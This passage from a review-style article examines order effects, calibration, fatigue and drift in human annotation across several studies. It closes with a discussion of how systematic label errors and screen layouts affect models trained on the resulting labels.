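Because these labels have only two values, b₁ here describes a change in odds. Based on the middle row, if a worker has a 50% chance of choosing a label after choosing the other one, the chance of repeating that label after choosing it would be about 45% for entailment and 37% for event order.

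The paper's text describes the coefficient on event order for all workers as small and negative, but its table gives it as positive 0.198, so one of them is wrong. The error matters little because the coefficient is not significant and the filtered groups show a clear negative effect. A positive coefficient would make sense, since workers who click the same label throughout raise it.

Mathur and colleagues say that either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain the negative results. The gambler's fallacy seems more likely for event order. Contrast can make an insult look mild after a threat, but it is hard to see how one pair of events could make the next pair seem to have happened in the opposite order.

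The emotion data showed little evidence of an order effect. Ten workers had rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative it was. No single emotion showed a significant effect. With all the ratings combined, b₁ was −0.03, but the effect disappeared among workers whose ratings correlated reasonably well with the experts'. Each emotion had only 1,000 ratings, and workers gave six other ratings between one anger score and the next, which may have weakened any influence of the first score on the second.

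In ratings of translation quality, b₁ had the opposite sign. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations of Spanish news conveyed the meaning of a reference text. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 batches of 100 sentences. Mathur and colleagues used hidden checks in every batch, such as repeated sentences and deliberately damaged translations, to sort workers into good, moderate and rejected. The overall b₁ was 0.030 for good workers, 0.037 for moderate ones and 0.192 for rejected ones, so careless workers' scores followed their own previous scores much more closely.

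The coefficient also changed during the batch.

| Part of the batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Good and moderate workers relied less on their last answer as they went on, whereas fatigue should make people rely on it more. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were calibrating, or working out what a score of 40 or 70 should stand for. Until they had settled this, the previous sentence was one of the few things they could compare a new one with. They had a lot to work out, because their only instructions were the question and the marks on the slider. The rejected workers showed no such trend, perhaps because they never tried to use the scale consistently.

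### An error that 15 workers share

Mathur and colleagues then compared translations that followed a low-scoring sentence with those that followed a high-scoring one. Scores are in units of each worker's own standard deviation.

| Workers averaged | Gap between translations after high-scoring and low-scoring sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.12 |

Averaging the labels of 15 workers removed only a third of the gap. Everyone saw the sentences of a batch in the same order, so the previous sentence skewed their labels in largely the same way.

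The gap is surprisingly large for such a small coefficient. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a b₁ of 0.03 would produce a gap of about 0.07. The regression may underestimate the effect because Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for these translations and used the workers' average as the gold label. That average included any error that the fixed order caused in everyone's scores, so controlling for it would hide part of the effect.

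The 0.12 gap could also be too large, because the comparison does not account for the quality of the current translation. The 12 batches contain 1,200 sentences, or about 400 in each third. If average scores vary by about 0.7 between sentences, luck in the ordering would typically produce a gap of about 0.05 in either direction. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap but could explain part of it, and adding workers would not remove that part either.

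This bias matters less for comparing translation systems than for judging individual translations. Comparisons average each system's scores over many sentences, and because the systems' outputs appeared in random order, the effects of good and bad preceding translations roughly cancel out. Mathur and colleagues therefore expect little effect on the rankings. The scores of individual translations remain biased, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to study errors or to train a program that scores translations automatically. Someone could also cheat by always placing a rival's output after a bad translation, and Mathur and colleagues think the resulting bias could be large enough to change a ranking.

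### Using the next item as a control

Researchers can also check for order effects by testing whether an annotator's current label correlates with the next item. The annotator has not seen that item yet, so any correlation must come from something other than its influence. Researchers can subtract this correlation from the apparent effect of the previous item.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, analysed 758,139 judgements from an app on which 1,137 people, mostly medical students, classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The app chose the images at random and told users after each answer whether they were right. Ren and colleagues scored each image by how many users had called it malignant, and grouped the judgements by the difference between the current image's score and the previous image's score.

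When the two images were moderately similar, the error rate was up to 4.1 percentage points higher than in the control. Nearly identical and very different pairs did not show this increase. Moderately similar pairs probably often include an ambiguous image, which people would get wrong more often anyway. The control pairs each image with the next one instead of the previous one, which produces just as many ambiguous images, so subtracting its error rate removes their effect.

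The influence of earlier images faded quickly. Ren and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors and found a peak increase of 3.1 points for the image just before, but only 0.6 points for the image four places back. They interpret this as assimilation, the same pull that Fischer and Whitney found with striped patterns. Immediate feedback did not eliminate it. The 4.1-point figure is the largest in any of 20 similarity groups, so the average effect across all images must be smaller.

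Mathur and colleagues had asked whether experts are also affected. A laboratory study, *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, suggests that they can be. Radiologists' judgements of simulated lesions in mammograms were strongly biased towards lesions they had seen more than five seconds earlier, while lesions they had not yet seen had no significant effect.

### Fewer hateful tweets towards the end of a batch

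An annotator's standards may also change gradually over a whole batch. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for such a change in labels they had collected earlier for an experiment with five screen layouts. The data covered 3,000 tweets, divided at random into 60 batches of 50. Each of 908 crowd workers in the US labelled one batch, so each batch had about 15 workers. This produced 44,550 labels for hate speech and the same number for offensive language.

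Beck and colleagues fitted a straight line to the share of tweets that received each label at each position. Workers were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. An analysis that allowed for differences between workers gave similar results.

The software had shuffled each batch once and then shown it in that order to everyone. A tweet in fortieth place was therefore always fortieth and always had the same 39 tweets before it. This leaves at least three explanations:

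- Workers may have become tired or bored and paid less attention to later tweets. Beck and colleagues favour this explanation, because the pattern across screen layouts did not fit their other ideas.
- Earlier tweets may have made later ones seem milder. Workers called more than half of the tweets offensive, so by the end of the batch they had seen a lot of offensive language.
- The shuffling may have failed, or may by chance have put slightly more hateful tweets near the start.

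Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that helps to show what is missing. They divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable habits of the annotator + circumstances at the time

To separate the effects of fatigue and distraction from those of the item itself, researchers need labels for the same item given under different circumstances. In the tweet data, each tweet always appeared at the same position, so anything that affected everyone at the fortieth position can't be distinguished from a property of the fortieth tweet.

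Chance is a more serious possibility than the paper's significance tests suggest. Only 60 tweets appeared first and only 60 others appeared fiftieth. The reported standard errors, which measure how much the slopes could vary by luck, are the size one would expect if all 44,550 labels were independent. But about 15 of those labels describe the same tweet, and a truly hateful tweet will get "hate speech" from most of the people who see it. With m labels per tweet and a correlation of r between two people's labels for the same tweet, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of

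√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

The table applies this to the two slopes with m = 15. A slope usually counts as significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

| Assumed correlation between two people's labels | Hate speech: standard errors from zero | Offensive language: standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent labels) | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

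The decline in offensive labels would probably remain after this correction, but the decline in hate speech labels might not. The slope was negative for both labels in all five layouts, but the layouts are not independent evidence because they all used the same tweets in the same positions. An unlucky shuffle would have biased all ten slopes in the same direction.

The tweet data also cannot show whether the labels got worse, because the analysis did not compare them with gold labels. If workers were too quick to call tweets offensive at first, the later labels could be more accurate.

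Some separate evidence suggests that the previous tweet matters. Beck's thesis reports that in the group's earlier work, annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful tweet than when it followed a less hateful one. This contrast effect would affect labels throughout the batch, but it would cause a steady decline only if it built up over many tweets.

### Hidden repeats

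A project can check for drift more directly by secretly showing annotators some items twice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, did this with two annotators who marked which examples they found annoying. Each saw 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator gave 61 of them the same label as before, and the second 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. These changes show no sign of drift, but there were so few that only a large drift would have been detectable.

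In the same study, the second annotator labelled two batches on different days. The rate at which they used "annoying" was flat within each batch but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% on one group of items. A straight line through all the labels would have made this jump look like a gradual rise, which could be mistaken for growing irritation.

### The first 25 tweets

Calibration seemed to explain the translation scores, and it should also affect how long people take to label. In *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels* (Räbiger, 2018), 44 computer science students in Germany and Turkey labelled tweets about the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They decided whether each tweet was relevant, whether it was factual and, if not, whether it was positive or negative. The software chose each student's tweets at random, so position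 was not tied to particular tweets, unlike in the hate speech data.

Students took longest over the first tweets, then sped up and settled into a roughly constant pace. The early phase lasted about 20 tweets for students who labelled 50 and about 40 for those who labelled 150. Nobody has explained this difference, but perhaps students with 150 tweets ahead of them felt less need to settle quickly. A follow-up analysis, *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018), combined the groups and put the end of the early phase at about 25 tweets.

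Bored people also speed up, so to test whether the labels had improved, Räbiger trained two simple programs for each student, one on labels from the early phase and one on the same number of labels from the end of the session. Each program predicted the student's label for a new tweet from that student's labels for the most similar tweets. The programs trained on later labels made better predictions in both countries.

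Räbiger concludes that later labels are more reliable, but the test measures consistency, because the programs had to predict the student's own labels and there was no gold standard. Both programs also had to predict labels from after the early phase, so if a student's standard changed after 20 tweets, the early labels would predict the later ones badly even if the early standard was better. The result fits the experiment by Chang and colleagues, in which careful annotators labelled clothes more accurately in the last 50 images than in the first 50. That experiment had correct answers to check against, which makes learning a more plausible explanation here too.

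The follow-up analysis compared programs trained on easy tweets with programs trained on difficult ones. A tweet counted as easy if students agreed on it, labelled it quickly and gave it labels that a program could predict with confidence. Räbiger and colleagues ran 54 comparisons for each phase, varying the number of training tweets and the similarity measure.

| Result | First 25 tweets | Next 25 tweets |
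|---|---|---|
| Easy tweets gave better predictions | 13 | 36 |
| No difference | 31 | 12 |
| Difficult tweets gave better predictions | 10 | 6 |

Räbiger and colleagues suggest that early labels contain so many mistakes that the tweets' difficulty hardly matters. The differences between the phases were statistically significant, but the test treated the 54 comparisons as independent even though they all reused the same students and tweets. The researchers call the study preliminary.

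An early phase of this kind could affect the decline that Beck and colleagues found. If workers used "offensive" too freely while learning and then became more selective, most of the drop would come in the first half of the batch. If they were getting tired, the drop would come later or continue to the end. A single straight line cannot show which of these patterns occurred.

Räbiger also looked for fatigue among the students who labelled 150 tweets and found only weak signs. In the Turkish group, labelling times varied slightly more from tweet 81 onwards. A few of those students said they had felt tired and had begun to worry when classmates who had only 50 tweets to label left.

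### What an Estonian annotator noticed

Annotators sometimes notice an order effect themselves, though analysts usually have to guess at the reason for one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Some texts received scores at opposite ends of the scale. Four months later, two of the annotators rated 250 texts again, 220 of which had caused strong disagreement the first time. The researchers did not tell them why these texts had been chosen.

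In an interview afterwards, one annotator suggested that context might explain some of the changes. After several subjective texts in a row, they might have unconsciously started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is a contrast effect, and Newell and Ruths gave a similar explanation for why people stopped writing "food" after five pictures of it. Each annotator saw the texts in a separate random order, so Gailit and colleagues think different contexts may explain part of the disagreement between annotators.

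On these 250 texts, the correlation between the two annotators rose from below 0.25 with the old scores to 0.68 with the new ones, although each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42. The improvement does not show that context had caused the original disagreement, because the researchers had picked most of the texts for having first scores that were unusually far apart, and such gaps tend to shrink on a second measurement whatever caused them. The other 30 texts, which had caused little or moderate disagreement, are too few to settle whether context was the cause.

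The annotator's remark is mainly useful as a hypothesis, because people can be wrong about what influenced them. Gailit and colleagues report no test of whether scores fell after a run of subjective texts. If the survey software kept each annotator's order, researchers could check this with the regression that Mathur and colleagues used. The average of the other annotators' scores could serve as the gold label. Those annotators saw the texts in different orders, so their average would not contain the same order effect.

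## Label quality over weeks and months of work

Researchers often treat it as settled that annotators get worse the longer they work. Abdulmumin and colleagues, who ran the Setswana project, cite three papers for the claim that performance falls with long sessions and repetition, and a fourth for the claim that annotators' biases build up over time. None of the four studies was designed to measure fatigue. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues compared crowd workers' labels with experts' on five language tasks, and Aniket Kittur and colleagues tested whether crowd workers could rate Wikipedia articles. In 2012 Gabriella Kazai and colleagues related workers' accuracy to their demographics and personality. In 2019 Mor Geva and colleagues showed that language models can learn to recognise which annotator wrote an example.

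In two long studies, the accuracy of crowd workers who labelled images for up to nine months hardly changed, while agreement among the three Setswana students fell steeply within ten weeks. Much of this difference may be because the first study scored each worker individually and the second compared the students with one another. The crowd workers could also leave whenever they liked, whereas all three students stayed to the end.

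### Nine million labels from crowd workers

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked other people's questions and answers. Other workers decided by majority vote whether each description or answer was correct. The researchers judged 1,000 of these themselves and agreed with the vote on 98.2%. Six months later, new workers voted on 15,000 of the descriptions and answers and reached the same result for 99.3%.

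The analysis covered people who had completed at least 100 tasks, each of which took three or four minutes and contained several annotations.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' scores changed by about three points on average, with some improving and others declining. Checkers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds per answer to under 3.4, without losing accuracy.

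The figures for checking are less informative than the others because each checker's own vote was part of the majority that Hata and colleagues used to score it. Three people voted on each question and answer. If all three answered at random, each would match the majority 75% of the time. If all three became lazy and accepted everything, they would match it every time.

In the other two tasks, describing images and writing questions, workers could put in less effort without making mistakes. One worker's descriptions were specific to each image at first but ended up as stock phrases that fitted almost any image. Hata and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in neighbouring tasks that were unique. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. They classed about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions as satisficers,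 though these figures depend on the cutoff they chose.

The results are also weak evidence about tiredness within a day. Hata and colleagues measured each worker's progress as a percentage of all the tasks that person ever did, so someone whose work got worse every evening and recovered overnight would look stable. Most of these people did not work very long hours. The median long-term worker spent about 23 hours describing images during the nine-month project, though the busiest 1% averaged the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

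### Workers who leave

Workers who tire or do badly may stop, and a study of those who remain will then show little decline. Suppose 80 of 100 workers lose ten points of accuracy in their first 50 tasks and quit, while the other 20 stay accurate and continue. An analysis of only the workers who completed at least 100 tasks would show no change in accuracy.

Hata and colleagues studied only people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which excluded most of those who started. Only 25% of the people describing images reached that minimum, along with 6% of those writing questions and 5% of those checking them. These people produced between 66% and 95% of the annotations, so their stability is somewhat reassuring for a client. However, it isn't evidence about whether labelling wears people out, because the study left out anyone who wore out and quit before 100 tasks.

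The objection is weaker for people who did more than 100 tasks. Each worker's record runs until that worker stopped, so if a long decline in accuracy had made people quit, their accuracy should be lower in their final tasks, but on average it is barely lower.

Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, recorded the work of people who gave up, which clients normally never see. In a project with more than 7,000 tasks, workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search. While 1,157 workers finished tasks, 4,104 abandoned one. Those who abandoned tasks made significantly worse judgements. As they went on, they also tended to become less accurate and to spend less time explaining their answers, unlike workers who finished.

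This is direct evidence that weaker workers leave and that some of them do worse work before they leave, but it concerns single tasks, not months of work. Tiredness also may not be the reason. When Han and colleagues surveyed 200 workers on two platforms, the workers said they abandoned tasks mainly because of low pay, the time a task took and unclear instructions.

### An experiment with two acceptance thresholds

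Workers might also appear stable because they do just enough to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues gave 1,134 new workers sets of 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase described part of an image. Three questions in each set were checks with known answers, and a worker's rating was the share of the last 30 checks they had got right. For some workers, a rating below 96% led to rejection, and for others the threshold was 70%. Anyone who got all three checks in a set right was paid for that set, whatever their rating. Only some workers could see their rating and the threshold.

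| Threshold | Average rating, threshold visible | Average rating, threshold hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

Neither the threshold nor its visibility made a significant difference. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%, which is good evidence that they weren't aiming for the minimum. But the checks were deliberately obvious. One paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such checks catch random clicking but may miss a slight loss of attention. The average worker also completed only about ten sets, or 40 minutes of work, so the experiment can't explain why quality stays stable over months.

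Of the 267 workers who faced a visible 96% threshold, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. Hata and colleagues conclude that workers whose usual accuracy is too low leave instead of changing how they work.

Many of those who left were probably ordinary workers who had been unlucky. The 96% threshold allowed only one mistake in 30 checks. The median worker in a pilot study scored 95.5%, and someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 45% chance of making at least two mistakes in 30 checks. This would also explain why the people who remained were not much more accurate than the other groups.

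Hata and colleagues also tested whether early work predicts later work, using people who had written at least 200 sets of questions and answers. A worker's average accuracy over the first five sets predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their sets with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the group average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points. Five sets contain 70 questions and answers and take about 20 minutes.

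With the first 200 sets and a more flexible model, the error fell to 1.4 points. That figure is partly circular, because the first 200 sets include some of the last tenth for anyone who did fewer than 222. All these predictions apply only to people who stayed, and a client can't tell in advance who will stay.

### Three students over ten weeks

The Setswana students' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.92 in the first of their seven batches to 0.60 in the last. The biggest drop was from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. The project's overall kappa of 0.76 doesn't show this decline. Agreement also fell from batch to batch in NaijaSenti, an earlier collection of tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but its creators didn't investigate why.

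Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet, such as long runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third.

Longer runs don't necessarily mean less thought. If tweets arrive in random order and an annotator uses the labels in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected average run is

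1 / (1 − Σp²)

The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If an annotator judged every tweet separately and used the labels in those proportions, runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets. With 62% neutral, 28% negative and 10% positive, they would average 1.9. Some of the increase may therefore have come from two students favouring one label, whether through laziness or because the tweets had changed. Shuffling the labels within each batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the increase the mix of labels can explain.

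The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine in the sixth batch. But speed did not predict agreement. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, and they labeled tweets they disagreed about just as fast as tweets they agreed about.

The best predictor was how far apart in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
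|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and a similar understanding of borderline cases. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in live online sessions.

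### Time gaps, exams and working together

The time gap grew from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Pressure from university work also grew. The students labelled the fifth batch between 10 and 18 April, when tests and deadlines were piling up at the end of the first quarter, and finished the seventh as the semester was ending. Anything that changed steadily between March and May could explain the decline.

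The published figures can be used to roughly separate the effects of time gap and batch. Randolph's kappa uses a fixed level of chance agreement, so the kappa for a group of tweets is the size-weighted average of the kappas for its parts. The last three batches contained about 1,500 tweets and had an average kappa of about 0.62. If the students labelled all of these more than a day apart, the remaining 650 or so tweets in the bottom row of the table came from earlier batches and had a kappa of about 0.7.

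On that assumption, agreement on tweets with gaps of more than a day was lower late in the project than early on, so differences between these four gap lengths cannot fully explain the decline. The gap still seems to matter within the earlier batches, where kappa would have ranged from 0.98 for the shortest gaps to about 0.7 for the longest. Abdulmumin and colleagues have released the time of every label, so other researchers could check this properly. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of exams from these data, because the project ran only once, on one university calendar.

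The kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high. It means any two students chose the same label about 98% of the time, although many tweets were ironic and could be labelled either negative or neutral. In *Consistency is Key*, people repeated their own earlier labels only about three quarters of the time, though the items were unusually contentious.

Three people working independently would also be unlikely to stay within a minute of one another for 901 tweets. If one took ten seconds per tweet and another eleven, they would be a minute apart after 60 tweets.

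The time gap between two people's labels should affect how often they agree only if something that influences both of them changes during the gap. Ordinary individual errors are as independent in the same minute as they are a week apart, so they would not produce this effect. Being equally tired would not make people choose the same label either, unless tiredness pushed them towards the same default.

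A simple explanation is that the students sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets, or saw one another's screens. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. There is no direct evidence that they discussed the tweets or saw one another's labels while working. A discussion shortly before a session might also have brought their judgements closer together.

If the students did confer, agreement may have fallen without any drop in quality. Suppose nearly all errors are confusions between two labels, such as negative and neutral. If the students work independently, a kappa of 0.92 implies that each is right about 97% of the time, and 0.60 implies about 80%. But each student could have been right 80% of the time throughout, and agreed so closely at first only because they made the same mistakes.

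In that case the later batches would be better, because voting corrects many independent mistakes but hardly any shared ones. Live group sessions might therefore raise agreement but make the final labels worse.

This is only one possibility, and the students may well have become tired or careless. The project has no gold labels to settle this, but an expert could relabel a random sample from the first and last batches without knowing which was which. A drop in the students' individual accuracy would mean their work had got worse, while no change would mean they had only become more independent.

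### Fatigue on a professional platform

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) analysed two jobs on a professional image-labelling platform. The jobs lasted only six days and two days, but the records show how long each person had been working without a break. In the longer job, 94 annotators answered yes-or-no questions about photographs taken from cars, such as whether an object was a human being. They gave more than a million answers, averaging 0.9 seconds each.

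Every question went to several people, and an answer counted as a "minority report" if it differed from the majority or was "can't solve". About 4.2% of answers were minority reports. Liao and colleagues modelled the chance of one like this:

log odds = ambiguity of the image + tendency of the annotator + β₁ × hours + β₂ × hours² + question and date

Here "hours" is the time since the annotator's last break of at least ten minutes. In the full model, β₁ was about −0.61 and β₂ about 0.19, so disagreement falls at first and then rises. The table shows what these values imply for someone who starts a session with a disagreement rate of 4.2%.

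| Hours without a break | Predicted disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 1.6 | 2.6% |
| 3.2 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 7.6% |

The early improvement could be a warm-up, like the calibration that seemed to explain the translation scores. The later rise looks like fatigue, but the evidence for that is weaker. Half of the sessions that Liao and colleagues examined in detail lasted 41 minutes or less, so most people stopped long before the predicted low point. A formula with a squared term also makes the curve rise as steeply as it fell. Annotators chose their own hours and may have ended bad sessions early.

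In the shorter job, which had 18 annotators, the full model showed no significant link between disagreement and time without a break. Even in the longer job, time worked improved the predictions only slightly. Knowing which annotator, and especially which image, was involved improved them far more. As in the other studies that compare each person's labels with the majority's, a mistake that most annotators made would count as correct.

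Liao and colleagues also proposed saving money by cancelling planned labels that would probably disagree with the majority. They tested this in a simulation using the records of the longer job. After 36 hours of ordinary labelling, a program estimated how likely each annotator was to disagree on each image, and updated the estimates every hour. It cancelled a planned label if disagreement was likely, at least three people had already answered the question, and no more than a fifth of them had dissented.

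The method removed just over 35% of the labels and left more than 99.9% of the majority answers unchanged, which would have saved about 92 hours of work. Removing the same number of labels at random changed more of the answers. An earlier version of the paper reported a saving of 60%. The saving depends on having plenty of spare labels, and each question originally had between five and twelve.

The method does not account for fatigue. The researchers left time worked out of the program's estimates because cancelling labels would change how long people worked without a break. The method also preserves majority answers by not asking people who are likely to dissent. If the majority is wrong, the error remains, and some of the evidence against it is never collected. The cuts would also be uneven across annotators. At the 35% level, nine of the 87 would have lost more than half of the work that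 remained after the first 36 hours.

### Labelling the same items again

Researchers can avoid comparing different people by asking one person to label the same items twice. In *Consistency is Key*, the share of labels that people repeated after two weeks ranged from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for judging whether an expression referred to something. Thirty crowd workers began the first task, but the results cover only the 16 who completed both rounds of all four tasks. If those who left were less careful, consistency among all 30 would have been lower.

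The two earlier studies that found lower consistency after longer gaps covered very different intervals. In 2010 Li and colleagues asked people to match words in a text with words in its translation, and to repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. In 2017 Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days. Neither result shows that people got worse at labelling, since they may have remembered more of their answers after a short gap.

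In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two annotators marked which uses of the phrase "rather than" annoyed them. Hidden repeats showed no clear drift, but each item was repeated within the same batch, so the repeats could not detect a change from one batch to the next. The annotators also labelled a third set later. The table shows how often they chose "annoying" for phrases from papers published in 2026.

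| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Later set | 17.9% | 5.0% |

The first annotator's rate rose only in the later set, while the second annotator's rate rose and then fell back. The items were different each time, and the later set also included phrases from papers written by AI models, so the changes may reflect the material as well as the annotators. But steadily growing irritation would not make the second annotator's rate rise and then fall.

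The first annotator reported finding the phrase more annoying as the work went on. Their labels in the first two batches hardly support this, because the overall rate of "annoying" was flat after the first fifth of the items. The one hint of a change is that the annotator called none of 143 phrases from 2019 papers annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second, a split that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have shown whether the annotator's standard had changed.

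## What these label errors do to trained models

Random mistakes partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of labels, as they do in an average. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage, because the model learns the pattern in the annotators' errors along with the patterns in the material.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Random label errors mostly make learning slower and more expensive. If 60% of comments containing a certain phrase are hostile, a simple model that flags the phrase when most of its training examples are labeled "hostile" should flag it. If annotators click the wrong button on one comment in five, regardless of content, they will label 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of these comments "hostile". The model still correctly flags the phrase, but the majority has shrunk from 10 points above half to 6, so it takes nearly three times as many examples to distinguish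 it from chance.

Errors tied to one class can change what the model learns. Suppose 60% of comments containing a phrase are hostile, and tired annotators who default to "not hostile" miss 30% of those but never mislabel a harmless one. They would label 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the comments "hostile", which is less than half, so the model would stop flagging the phrase. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the random case, but collecting more labels with the same bias would just increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

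Errors can also cluster on difficult items. Suppose annotators label 1,000 comments as hostile or not hostile, and 100 of the comments are sarcastic. They label the other 900 correctly but guess at random on the sarcastic ones. Only about 50 labels, or 5% of the total, are wrong, but a model can't learn which sarcastic comments are hostile from random guesses, however many it is trained on.

The effect of a comment's position in the labeling order depends on whether position is related to content. Suppose a project labels newspaper comments first and gaming-forum comments second, and 40% of each are hostile. If annotators miss 30% of the hostile comments in the second half, they label 40% of the newspaper comments as hostile but only 28% of the forum comments. The model learns that the forum is milder. If the project had shuffled the comments, both shares would be about 34%, and the model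 would underestimate hostility but treat the two sources alike.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label error, but that systematic errors push them in one direction and standard training does not correct this. Test labels usually contain the same errors, so one way to expose the problem is to test a model on labels that other people gave under different conditions.

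### Five screen layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, did this with screen layouts. They collected the hate speech and offensive language labels in which Beck and colleagues later found a slight decline over each batch. They randomly assigned each of the 917 crowd workers to one of five layouts, and each tweet received labels from three workers in each layout.

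| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

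Annotators used each label least often when both were on one screen. They applied "hate speech" a quarter more often when they went through all the tweets for hate speech first. The tweets were the same and annotators were randomly assigned to layouts, so the layout must have caused at least the larger differences. The smaller ones are less certain. The paper reports a highly significant difference in hate speech labels between the two tweet-by-tweet layouts, but the gap is only 1.4 points, about two standard errors if every label were independent.

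Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. They offer several explanations for its low rates. Annotators may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on when both applied. Seeing the two categories side by side may have made them exaggerate the difference, or the order of the buttons may have mattered. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

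The researchers then trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, separately on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested every model on the other 750 tweets, against each layout's labels and against all the labels combined. Their main score was balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on tweets with the label being predicted and on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%. On the combined labels, the models scored between 77.2% and 80.2% for offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% for hate speech. The one-screen layout produced the weakest model for offensive language, and the layout that asked about hate speech second for each tweet produced the weakest model for hate speech.

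Models did not score best on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels, which suggests that they did not learn a different definition of hate speech from each layout. Their scores did depend on which layout was used to collect the test labels. Against labels from the one-screen layout, models for offensive language scored below average, while models for hate speech had their highest scores. A team comparing two models tested on labels from different layouts could therefore mistake the effect of the layout for a difference between the models.

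The models' predictions suggest that training removed some, but not all, of the disagreement between layouts. For hate speech, the layouts' majority labels agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60). Predictions from the models trained on them agreed more (0.75 to 0.84), as one would expect if much of the disagreement was random. For offensive language, the four models trained on separate-screen labels agreed closely (0.86 to 0.90), but the one-screen model agreed with them less (0.68 to 0.75), so some of the difference between that layout and the others remained after training. Kern and colleagues did not collect a second set of labels with the same layout, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect from changing annotators alone.

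The researchers also trained models on gradually increasing amounts of data. For offensive language, the learning curves were similar. For hate speech, the model needed more examples to reach an acceptable score when annotators had labelled hate speech in a second round, after labelling all the tweets for offensive language. The researchers trained only one model at each size, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

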